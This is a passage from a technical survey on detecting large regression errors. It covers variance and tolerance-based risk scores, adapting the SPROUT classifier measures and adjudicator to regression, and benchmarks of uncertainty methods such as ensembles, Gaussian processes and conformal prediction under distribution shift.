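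The tolerance can change which of two predictions is more likely to count as wrong. Suppose a bus always misses its predicted time by 4 minutes, while a ferry arrives exactly on time in 90% of cases and misses by 20 minutes in the other 10%. When they miss, both are early as often as late. The variance is 16 for the bus and 40 for the ferry. The ferry prediction is wrong 10% of the time whether the tolerance is 5 minutes or 3, but the bus prediction is never wrong with a tolerance of 5 minutes and always wrong with a tolerance of 3.

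Variance ranks the ferry as riskier, which is right for squared loss and for a tolerance of 5 minutes but wrong for a tolerance of 3 minutes. If the distributions were normal and centred on the prediction, ranking by variance would match ranking by chance of error at every tolerance, so variance would be a safe score. If the operator knows only the variance σ², Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of error at tolerance ε to σ²/ε². At a tolerance of 5 minutes, that limit is 4% for the train, far above the 0.6 in a million that a normal distribution gives. For the car, the limit is above 100%, so it gives no information.

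One response is to define uncertainty as the expected value of the loss the operator cares about. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) traces this idea to earlier work and uses it to build measures for regression. With squared loss, uncertainty is the variance, while with a fixed tolerance it is the chance that the error exceeds that tolerance. A detector designed for one loss may therefore rank predictions badly for the other.

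### From agreement to distance

A detector can check whether two classifiers agree, but this check doesn't work for two regressors, which almost never predict exactly the same number. The detector can use the distance between their predictions instead, though distance is less informative than disagreement.

If a base classifier is wrong and its checker is right, the two must disagree, and if both are right, they must agree. Neither holds for regressors. Suppose a journey takes 50 minutes and a prediction counts as right if it is within 5 minutes of that. If the base regressor predicts 44 and the checker predicts 46, the base is wrong and the checker is right, but they are only 2 minutes apart. If the base predicts 46 and the checker predicts 54, both are right, but they are 8 minutes apart. A detector that uses this distance as its error score would therefore rate the right base prediction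 as more likely to be wrong than the wrong one.

A weaker guarantee remains. If the base regressor misses by more than the tolerance ε and the checker misses by at most δ, their predictions must differ by more than ε − δ. With a tolerance of 5 minutes and a checker accurate to within 2, rejecting every prediction that differs from the checker's by more than 3 minutes catches every error. It also rejects some acceptable predictions, such as one that misses by 4 minutes when the checker is exactly right. As the checker's maximum error approaches the tolerance, the threshold must approach zero, and the detector rejects almost everything.

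Distance also fails to detect noise. A perfect checker would predict 50 minutes for both the train and the car, because 50 is the right average for each. Checkers in classification have a similar problem, since two good classifiers may choose the same class for an ambiguous image, but their class probabilities can reveal the ambiguity.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty for an ensemble in which each member m outputs an average μₘ and a variance σₘ²:

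total variance = mean of the σₘ² + variance of the μₘ

The mean of the members' variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which is the noise in the outcomes. The variance of their predicted averages reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the models have not learned. Suppose three members predict averages of 49, 50 and 51 minutes for the car journey, each with a variance of 100. The total variance is 100.67, of which disagreement between the members contributes only 0.67. If the members predicted only averages, the operator would see a standard deviation of 0.8 minutes for a prediction that is typically off by several minutes.

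De Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021), in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, rebuilt an existing classification score for regression. The original compares a classifier's answer with that of a modified nearest-neighbour classifier. Their version, RETRO, discards the 10% of training examples on which the regressor made its largest errors and finds the new input's nearest neighbours among the rest. It then computes

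R = −(β d₁ + (1 − β) d₂)

Here d₁ is the average distance from the input to its neighbours, and d₂ is the distance between the prediction and the neighbours' average true outcome. The weight β is 0.5 by default. A lower R indicates more uncertainty.

Across 117 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between R and the size of the error averaged −0.56, but it ranged from almost 0 to almost −1. Noise may partly explain why the correlation is weak. For example, past train journeys of 49, 50 and 51 minutes have the same average as past car journeys of 40, 50 and 60, so d₂ is 0 for both. RETRO might still detect some of the difference through d₁, because it discards more of the noisy examples and so leaves the car journey with more distant neighbours.

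### Units

A maximum softmax probability of 0.9 has no units, so it is the same kind of quantity whether the model classifies road signs or hospital scans. But a standard deviation has the units of the target. A standard deviation of 10 minutes is also 600 seconds or 0.17 hours, so a fixed threshold of 5 would give different decisions depending on the unit.

Changing the target's unit doesn't change how a single such score ranks a regressor's predictions, but it can change the ranking when a detector combines several scores. In RETRO, switching from minutes to seconds multiplies d₂, which depends on the neighbours' outcomes, by 60 but doesn't change d₁, their distance from the input. Unless someone rescales the data first, d₂ then counts for far more than d₁.

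Entropy has a counterpart for continuous outcomes, called differential entropy, which *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) uses for regression. For a normal distribution it is

H = ½ log(2πe σ²)

In minutes, this gives 1.42 for the train and 3.72 for the car. In hours, the values are −2.68 and −0.37. The order is the same, but negative values fall outside the range of a rule trained on classification entropy, which SPROUT scales to run from 0 to 1. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats variance as the standard replacement for entropy in regression. Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* that most formal studies of uncertainty measures have focused on classification, so there is less theory to guide this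 choice in regression.

De Bie and colleagues acknowledge that the value of R depends largely on the dataset and model. As an optional remedy, they rescale it so that the lowest score in the training set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This removes the units but doesn't make scores comparable between tasks. A rescaled score of 0.1 means a prediction looks poor relative to its own training set, which might correspond to a high risk of error in one task and a low risk in another. A single extreme training example can also shift all the other scores.

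If the operator has set a tolerance, dividing the standard deviation by it works better. With a tolerance of 5 minutes, the standard deviations become 0.2 for the train and 2 for the car, and these values don't depend on the unit. If the errors are normally distributed around the prediction, a value of 2 always means a 62% chance that the error exceeds the tolerance, for both journey times and house prices.

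### SPROUT's nine measures

Neither SPROUT paper gives regression versions of its measures, so the last column below shows one possible conversion for a regressor that outputs a single number.

| Score | What happens to it | Possible regression version |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence range (UM1) | Survives in its simpler form | Share of features outside their usual range in the whole training set |
| 1 − MSP (UM2) | Has no input | None |
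| Entropy (UM3) | Has no input | None |
| Bayesian uncertainty (UM4) | Needs a new definition | Variance from a separate regressor that outputs a distribution |
| One checker (UM5) | Needs a new definition | Distance from the checker's prediction, divided by the tolerance |
| Groups of checkers (UM6) | Needs a new definition | Average of these distances over the group |
| Feature bagging (UM7) | Needs a new definition | Average distance from regressors trained on different parts of the data |
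| Neighbour agreement (UM8) | Needs a new definition | Spread of the true outcomes among the nearest training examples |
| Reconstruction loss (UM9) | Survives unchanged | Error of an autoencoder when it rebuilds the input |

Khokhar and colleagues define the confidence range in two ways. When the training data have class labels, they compute a usual range for each feature within each class and use the class that the input fits best. Without class labels, they compute one range per feature, and only this version works for regression.

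The two remaining scores depend only on the input. They can support what Hendrickx and colleagues call novelty rejection, which withholds predictions on inputs unlike the training data, but not ambiguity rejection, which withholds them where the model can't recover the right relationship, for instance because the outcomes vary too much. The car journey may closely resemble those in the training data and still have a 62% chance of error, which neither score would detect.

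Measuring the spread of the regressor's predictions for the nearest training examples is not enough to adapt neighbour agreement to regression. A smooth regressor might predict between 49 and 51 minutes for every neighbour of both journeys, so the spread would measure how quickly its output changes nearby rather than how noisy the outcomes are.

The neighbours' true outcomes do contain the noise. With 19 neighbours, as in SPROUT, the estimated standard deviation would typically be off by about 17% if the outcomes are normal, which is accurate enough to tell a standard deviation of 1 minute from one of 10. Neighbour agreement added almost nothing to the supervised tabular monitor, but it could be one of the most useful scores in regression because the checkers and the two surviving scores do not detect noise.

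Little of that monitor would carry over to regression, based on the importances that Zoppi and colleagues published for its scores. The two scores that carry over account for 5% of the total, the two that would have no input for 6%, and the five that need a new definition for 89%. These shares apply to classification, so they don't predict how much each score would contribute in regression.

### Retraining the adjudicator

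The existing adjudicator couldn't run on the new set of scores because it requires all eleven of the original ones. Filling the gaps with new numbers wouldn't help, because a random forest compares each score with fixed cut-offs it learned in training. A cut-off of 0.3 on a checker score that runs from −1 to 1 would be meaningless for a distance in minutes.

The training labels also have to change. A regression adjudicator is trained on predictions labeled by whether their errors exceed a tolerance, so raising the tolerance from 5 to 10 minutes would relabel every prediction that misses by between 5 and 10. An operator could avoid training a separate adjudicator for each tolerance by training one to predict the size of the error, then applying the tolerance as a threshold on that prediction. However, the bus and the ferry show that ranking by average error can't be best for every tolerance.

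Cheng and colleagues take another route, which avoids estimating the variance. They train a regressor h and a rejector r together with the loss

(h(x) − y)² ℓ(r(x), −1) + c(x) ℓ(r(x), +1)

Here c(x) is the cost of rejecting, and ℓ is an ordinary two-class loss in which +1 means accept and −1 means reject. The squared error gets more weight when the rejector favours accepting, and c(x) gets more weight when it favours rejecting. They prove that, under certain conditions on ℓ, the best possible rejector makes the same decisions as the variance rule. However, because the rejection cost is part of the training loss, an operator may have to retrain the rejector if that cost changes.

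In either approach, errors on the regressor's training data can mislead. De Bie and colleagues deliberately trained some models to make almost no errors on their training data. An adjudicator trained on such errors would learn that the regressor is nearly always right, even if it fails on new data. Khokhar and colleagues avoid the equivalent problem in classification by computing their scores on the 30% of each dataset that they did not use to train the classifier.

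### Classifiers that output only labels

Some classifiers also don't output the probabilities required to apply Chow's rule. If a classifier returns only "stop", the sharp and blurred photographs get identical outputs, just as the two journeys do. Seldon's function for classifiers accepts only probabilities or logits and stops with an error if the user specifies any other output type. Khokhar and colleagues state that their monitor's only assumption about a classifier is access to its output probabilities.

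A classifier that outputs only labels is still easier to monitor than a regressor that outputs only averages. MSP and entropy are unavailable because they need class probabilities, but SPROUT's other seven measures need at most the predicted class. Labels either match or don't, so the checkers need no tolerance or units, and an adjudicator could keep the original definition of an error.

### Regressors that output a distribution

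Some regressors output a variance as well as a mean. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen et al., 2026) studies models that output a normal distribution. Under that distribution, the best decision is to predict when the variance is at most the penalty for abstaining, which is as direct as applying Chow's rule to softmax probabilities. Quantile regression, which estimates the values that the outcome should fall below with given probabilities, can also supply a score, such as the distance between the 5% and 95% values.

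The reported variance can be wrong, however, just as softmax probabilities can. A common training loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low when the model gave a high probability density to the true outcome. For a normal distribution it is, apart from a constant,

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

For a given error, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean μ is proportional to 1/σ², so it is a hundred times weaker when the model predicts a standard deviation of 10 than when it predicts 1. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* warns that training therefore neglects the regions the model fits badly. The model may learn to predict a large variance there instead of improving its prediction of the mean. A detector would rightly reject such predictions, but the operator would lose coverage that a better-trained model could have kept.

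A good NLL on test data doesn't prove that the variances suit the operator's decisions either. Schneider and colleagues show that ranking models by NLL is equivalent to averaging the cost of their decisions over many possible abstention costs λ, with weights proportional to 1/λ². Costs between 1 and 2 get a hundred times as much weight as costs between 100 and 200. A model that does well when the abstention cost is close to zero can therefore have a better NLL than one that does better at the operator's actual cost. Kelen, Jung and Benczur also found in *Quantification vs. Reduction* that uncertainty about the variance has almost no effect on the NLL.

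Even an accurate variance may describe only the largest group in the data. Shah and colleagues constructed an example with two groups, one of which makes up 90% of the population. Both have the same average outcome for any input, but their variances depend on a feature X₂ in opposite ways. With the other feature at 0.5, the variances are:

| Value of X₂ | Majority | Minority | Both groups together |
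|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.185 |

Without group labels, the variance rule rejects inputs with a high X₂ first. Those are the minority's most predictable cases, so the minority's error among accepted predictions rises as the detector becomes stricter. Shah and colleagues observed the same pattern in real data on medical expenses, where accepting fewer predictions made the accepted ones more accurate for women, the larger group, and less accurate for men. A variance learned from one population may fail in the same way on another with a different mix of people.

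### Sorting the target into bins

A developer can also turn regression into classification by dividing the target into ranges and training a model to output a probability for each. This has to happen during training, because sorting a finished prediction of 50 minutes into the range from 45 to 55 produces a label without a probability.

With that range as a class, a well-calibrated model would give it a probability of almost 100% for the train and 38% for the car. One minus the MSP then equals the chance of missing by more than 5 minutes, so the bin width sets the tolerance. The two are exactly equal only because 50 is in the middle of its range. A train journey with an average of 55 minutes and the same standard deviation of 1 minute would be split evenly between two ranges, so its MSP would be only 50%, although a prediction of 55 would almost never miss by more than 5 minutes.

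Narrower bins specify the outcome more precisely but lower the MSP. With 1-minute bins, the MSP would be about 38% for the train and 4% for the car. An MSP of 38% can therefore indicate a very reliable prediction or a poor one, depending on the bin width.

MSP and entropy also ignore the order of the bins. Suppose a model predicts a journey time by giving 50% probability to the bin around 50 minutes and 25% each to the bins around 40 and 60. For another journey, it again gives 50% to the bin around 50 minutes, but 25% each to the bins around 30 and 70. The two predictions have the same MSP and entropy, but their standard deviations are about 7 and 14 minutes.

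Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, developed uncertainty measures that account for the order of classes. On 23 tabular datasets with ordered classes, these measures detected errors significantly better than standard entropy and variance.

They advise against building the order of the classes into the training loss, though. If three neighbouring classes are equally likely, a loss based on the average distance is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the middle one. That may be the best single guess, but it makes the model look certain. The usual classification loss is lowest when the model gives each class a probability of one third.

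These cases occur in both classification and regression. A regressor that reports an accurate distribution can follow Chow's rule once the operator sets a tolerance. A classifier that grades a disease as mild, moderate or severe needs more than its MSP if mistaking severe disease for mild is worse than mistaking it for moderate. Before reusing a score, an operator has to check what the new model outputs and what counts as an error in the new task.

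## How well large regression errors can be detected

To reject a regressor's worst predictions, an operator must add a method that estimates the likely error of each prediction. Several established methods do this. They help to varying degrees on data similar to the training data, but most of them greatly underestimate the likely error when the data change.

### What the tools output

| Tool | How it works | Output |
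|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | One model learns both the average outcome and the spread around it | An average and a variance |
| Ensemble | Several networks learn the same task from different random starting points | An average, and a variance that grows when the networks disagree |
| Gaussian process | A statistical model predicts from similar training examples | An average, and a variance that grows with distance from the training data |
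| Quantile regression | A model learns the values that the outcome should fall below 2.5% and 97.5% of the time | An interval |
| Conformal prediction | A procedure measures another model's errors on held-out cases and sets the interval width to match | An interval |

Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout resemble ensembles, but they draw many slightly different networks from a single trained one.

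An operator who has a variance can apply the variance rule directly. If the operator has an interval and a tolerance instead, the detector can reject a prediction when either end of the interval is further from the prediction than the tolerance. In the earlier example of the train and car journeys, both predictions are 50 minutes, and the standard deviations are 1 minute for the train and 10 for the car. If the times follow normal distributions, the 95% intervals run from about 48 to 52 minutes for the train and from about 30 to 70 for the car. At a tolerance of 5 minutes, the detector accepts the train prediction and rejects the car prediction.

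This rule also limits undetected errors. The detector accepts a prediction only when its whole interval lies within the tolerance, so an accepted prediction can be wrong only if the outcome falls outside the interval. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, whereas a detector's coverage is the share of predictions it accepts. If interval coverage is 95%, at most 5% of all predictions can be both accepted and wrong. If it drops to 60%, the limit rises to 40%.

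The simplest conformal method, split conformal prediction, chooses q so that about 95% of the held-out errors are below it, then uses the interval ŷ ± q for every input. These intervals all have the same width, so a detector based on width would accept everything or reject everything. Conformal prediction is useful for rejection only if the widths vary, as in ŷ ± qσ(x), where σ(x) is the standard deviation from a Gaussian process.

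### Detection on familiar data

In *Beyond the Norms*, Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) built detectors for errors above a chosen tolerance. Their method estimates how the errors are distributed for each input and draws pairs of simulated errors from that distribution. A small network then scores the pairs, learning to give high scores to training examples where the regressor's error exceeded the tolerance.

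The method and several simpler ones were tested on eight public datasets without distribution shift. The best AUROC from any detector ranged from about 0.72 to 0.97. The table gives these best values, with tolerances in standard deviations of the target.

| Task | Tolerance | Predictions that are wrong | AUROC | Acceptable predictions rejected when catching 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship turbine condition | 0.175 | 2.6% | 0.97 | 11% |
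| Power plant output | 0.3 | 14.1% | 0.72 | 68% |
| Wine quality | 0.1 | 87.4% | 0.95 | 11% |
| Wine quality | 0.5 | 46.8% | 0.72 | 72% |

To catch 90% of the errors on the power plant, an operator would have to reject about 71% of all predictions, and only 18% of the rejected predictions would be wrong. Precision is also about 18% on the ship turbine, but there the detector rejects only 13% of predictions. The two rows for wine quality show how much changing the tolerance can matter on the same data.

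Altieri and colleagues point out that no detector can help if every prediction has the same chance of exceeding the tolerance. This happens when a regressor predicts the average well and the noise is equally large everywhere, a standard textbook assumption. The power plant data may be close to this case.

Selective regression measures how far the average error falls as the detector rejects more predictions, so it needs no tolerance. In *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation*, Pugnana, Mougan and Nielsen (2023) train copies of a regressor on resampled versions of its training data, then combine the spread of the copies' predictions with the errors to estimate a variance for each input.

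On 69 tabular datasets, with XGBoost as the regressor, rejecting half the predictions this way cut the mean squared error by about 45% on average. Rejecting half at random would leave it unchanged. Because the errors are squared, the typical error in the target's own units falls by only about 26%.

The method from *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* trains a second model on the first one's squared errors, and it reduced error by only 11%. XGBoost can fit its training data very closely, so its errors there are misleadingly small. The method accepted roughly as many predictions as intended in only 41% of experiments, and Pugnana and colleagues counted every shortfall as no improvement. The 11% therefore reflects badly placed thresholds as well as poor ranking.

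With linear regression, which overfits less, the same method ranked first, though not significantly ahead of the resampling method. With random forests, all but one of the methods were statistically indistinguishable. The best detection method therefore depended on the regressor, even though the researchers refitted every method for each regressor.

A model that predicts a whole distribution allows another rule. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, measure error with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the predicted distribution with the outcome. They prove that the best rule then rejects an input when

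∫ F(u)(1 − F(u)) du > λ

Here F(u) is the probability that the outcome is at most u, and λ is the penalty for rejecting. For a normal distribution, the left side equals σ/√π, which is 0.56 minutes for the train and 5.6 minutes for the car. Unlike differential entropy, the left side is never negative, but it still has the target's units.

Dombry and Zaoui used random forests that predict distributions, and reduced the average error by 26% to 29% on three datasets by rejecting half the predictions. They set the threshold from unlabelled inputs, which controls how many predictions the detector rejects but not how large the remaining errors are. On concrete strength, replacing a nearest-neighbour model with the forest would have helped more than adding a detector, because the forest had an error of 3.55 without rejecting any predictions, while the nearest-neighbour model still had an error of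 3.63 after rejecting 90% of its predictions.

*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares four scores on two tasks. The first is estimating depth in photographs, with noise added to the test images. The second is predicting the shape of holes etched in semiconductor wafers, using proprietary data. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the size of the error.

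| Score | Depth | Wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential learning (a network that predicts a distribution over averages and variances) | 0.14 | −0.18 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Ensemble | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Hyperspherical confidence mapping | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The ensemble ranked errors moderately well on the depth task but barely at all on the wafer task. Hyperspherical confidence mapping, the new method, splits each prediction into a size R and a direction vector that should have length 1. Its uncertainty score is R times the difference between that length and 1. If R is accurate, the error must be at least about as large as the score, so an operator can reject any prediction whose score exceeds the tolerance. But a low score doesn't guarantee a small error, and the method's predictions were less accurate than the ensemble's on both tasks.

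### Twelve methods under distribution shift

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method aimed for intervals that contain 95% of outcomes. The tests had three levels:

- Without shift, the training and test data are random samples from the same conditions.
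- Under soft shift, the two overlap, but the test data lean towards one end of a physical variable, such as temperature. The engine and air sensor datasets below needed different versions of this test.
- Under hard shift, the model meets conditions that its training data barely represent, if at all.

On five datasets, hard shift means extrapolation. The models have to predict the strength of concrete older than any in training, the heating load of buildings with more glazing, power plant output in hotter weather, the resistance of yacht hulls at higher speeds, and the condition of ship turbines at higher speeds. On the other two, the inputs look like those in training, but their relationship to the outcome changes. Aircraft engines develop a new kind of fault, and an air-quality sensor calibrated before December stays in use through the winter.

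The table shows mean interval coverage. Width is the average interval width under hard shift, as a share of the target's full range.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
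| NGBoost (boosted trees with a predicted variance) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile random forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| LightGBM quantile model (boosted trees) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Quantile neural network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Split conformal prediction | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
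| Weighted conformal quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 (answered cases only) | 0.36 |

Without shift, the four conformal methods had interval coverage of at least 0.946 on every dataset. Under hard shift, mean coverage fell to between 0.40 and 0.75 for the 11 methods that always answer. Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference in these methods' rankings, but a test on seven datasets has little power.

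Soft shift did less damage on average, but the ensemble's interval coverage was 0.91 overall and only 0.81 in the worst subgroup. On three of the datasets, the subgroups are bands of the variable that shifts, so the worst subgroup is the one furthest from the training data.

Tree-based models failed under extrapolation because they predict a constant beyond their last split. In one run on the heating data, the quantile forest and conformal quantile regression predicted an average load of 22.8 for the most heavily glazed buildings, when the true average was 25.4. They had learned the value of 22.8 at the highest glazing level in training. Their intervals did not shift either. Interval coverage for the tree-based methods that always answer was only 0.02 to 0.04. Conformal calibration didn't help, because it measured errors where the predictions were still good.

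Gaussian processes give wider intervals farther from the training data. How much wider depends on the kernel, the function that sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. On the ship turbines, the default kernel gave intervals twice as wide as the target's full range. These contained every outcome, so they score well on interval coverage, but a detector using them would probably reject every prediction. Tuning selected a different kernel, and coverage fell to 0.80. On the heating data, tuning raised coverage from 0.08 to 0.48.

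Gains from tuning on training data barely predicted gains on test data under hard shift. Lawal and colleagues tuned eight methods on training data alone and compared the gains there with the gains on the test data, using a score that penalizes both wide intervals and true values that fall outside them. The rank correlation between the two was 0.33 without shift, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. Under hard shift, the tuned model beat the default settings in 49% of cases.

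A careless choice of calibration data can reduce interval coverage even without shift. The engine data contain many measurements of each engine. When Lawal and colleagues drew calibration cases at random from all measurements, the same engines appeared in the training and calibration data, so the calibration errors were too small. For split conformal prediction, coverage on new engines fell from 0.96 to 0.90, and the intervals became narrower, which made the predictions look more reliable.

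### The right order on the wrong scale

Under hard shift, the ensemble still ranked its errors fairly well. The rank correlation between interval width and error had a median of 0.65 across datasets, compared with about 0.22 for the tree-based quantile methods and 0 for split conformal prediction. The ensemble's networks disagreed more where their errors were larger, but the increase was too small, and the intervals contained only 60% of outcomes.

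A detector can therefore still rank predictions correctly when its threshold is wrong. Suppose the errors follow normal distributions and the ensemble understates every standard deviation by the same factor. If its 95% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes, that factor is about 2.3. An operator who tolerates errors of up to 5 minutes might reject predictions with more than a 10% chance of a larger error, which corresponds to a predicted standard deviation above 3.0 minutes. The true standard deviation at that threshold is 7.1 minutes, so the chance of an error over 5 minutes is 48%.

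Dividing the threshold by 2.3 would restore the 10% limit and leave the order unchanged. The operator can estimate this factor from labelled cases collected in the new conditions. With 50 independent cases, the estimate would typically be off by about 10%.

Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a correction fitted to the old conditions would work in the new ones. A single factor probably wouldn't work, because the ensemble's intervals already contained 96% of outcomes in the old conditions. The fitted factor would therefore be close to 1 and would hardly change the threshold.

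### Rejecting for lack of evidence

Weighted conformal quantile regression is the only one of the 12 methods that can return no answer. It estimates how much more common each kind of input is in the new data than in the old, then gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new data. It also gives a weight to the new input, whose unknown error it treats as infinite. If that weight exceeds 5% of the total, no finite interval can reach 95% coverage, so the method rejects the prediction.

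With equal weights, an answer takes at least 19 calibration cases. Unequal weights reduce the amount of information in the sample to an effective size of

(Σ wⱼ)² / Σ wⱼ²

Under soft shift, the effective size was only 12 on the heating data, where the method rejected 54% of predictions, and 7 on the yacht data, where it rejected 76%. Knowing the exact weights would not have solved the problem. In a test on six datasets, the method rejected 28% of predictions with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones.

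Under hard shift, the method rejected 85% of predictions on average, and 98% on the five extrapolation datasets. Rejecting predictions is reasonable when evidence is missing, but it doesn't identify which ones are wrong. On the power plant, the method rejected 95% of predictions even though the typical error of the other methods had grown only 1.4-fold. Many of the rejected predictions were probably about as good as those the operator had accepted before.

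The few answers it gives can also be unreliable. On concrete, it answered only 3% of cases, about eight per run, and 67% of those outcomes fell inside their intervals. It answered 63% of cases on the engines, with 97% of outcomes inside their intervals, and 32% on the air sensor, with 95% inside. Those results weren't guaranteed, because reweighting familiar inputs can't correct for a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes.

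### Which failures come from regression

Some of these problems appear even without a shift. Under familiar conditions, the LightGBM quantile model's intervals contained only 81% of outcomes, and the ensemble could barely rank the wafer errors. Both had to estimate a spread, which classifier training provides but ordinary regression training does not.

Classifiers fail under shift in much the same ways. A classification tree also gives constant probabilities beyond its last split, and conformal guarantees can fail for classifiers too.

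Shift can do more damage in regression, though, because the size of an error has no upper limit. Under hard shift, the typical error grew 14-fold on the ship turbines and 70-fold on the yachts, whose resistance rises steeply with speed. Across 77 combinations of method and dataset, error growth and loss of interval coverage had a rank correlation of 0.74. Mean interval coverage was 0.46 on the five extrapolation datasets and 0.81 on the two with familiar inputs.

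Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *PAGER*, studied how regressors perform on target values missing from their training data. They found that uncertainty can be low where the error is large, so they combined it with a second score. Their network predicts an input's target value from a training example, called an anchor, and the difference between the input and the anchor. The spread of predictions over many anchors measures uncertainty. For the second score, the new input becomes the anchor, and the network predicts the known target values of training examples. Large errors in these predictions suggest that the new input doesn't fit the learned pattern.

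On nine tabular tasks with a gap in the training targets, an average of 6% of the predictions that PAGER placed in its two lowest-risk groups were among the worst fifth of all predictions. The figure was 12% for DEUP, which trains a second model to predict errors, and 16% for DataSUITE, which looks for inconsistent inputs. Random grouping would give 20%. PAGER sets its group boundaries from the test data, and the most uncertain quarter of predictions always lands in a moderate-risk or high-risk group. An operator can use PAGER to decide which predictions to check first, but not to determine whether any error exceeds a tolerance.

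### Detectors on a new regressor

None of these studies applies a frozen detector to a regressor other than the one it was fitted to. Altieri and colleagues describe their framework as applicable to any type of regressor, but their main experiments use one network architecture and fit a new detector each time. Pugnana and colleagues tested five types of regressor, but also refitted the detector for each. PAGER needs a network trained with anchors, or at least a new output layer trained that way. In *Estimating regression errors without ground truth values*, Tiittanen, Oikarinen and colleagues (2019) had already proposed a framework for any family of regression functions, but a method that works for any family may still need to be fitted to each model.

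*Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) computes an uncertainty score from 18 models that predict the forces on atoms. The models have different architectures, and the more accurate ones get priority. Across 1,139 arrangements of tungsten atoms, the score correlated strongly with force errors. Disagreement within a fixed group of models can flag arrangements that are hard for most of them, but it is the same whichever outside model an operator monitors, so it can't reveal errors that only that model makes.

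Researchers could use the engineering benchmark to test transfer directly. They could train a rule on the neural networks' results from six datasets to predict whether an error exceeds a tolerance, using interval width divided by that tolerance. They could then apply the rule unchanged to the Gaussian process on the seventh dataset. The ship turbines would be a demanding choice for the seventh, because the Gaussian process's intervals there were wider than the target's full range, while the networks' intervals under hard shift were usually too narrow, so the same width could indicate very different risks.
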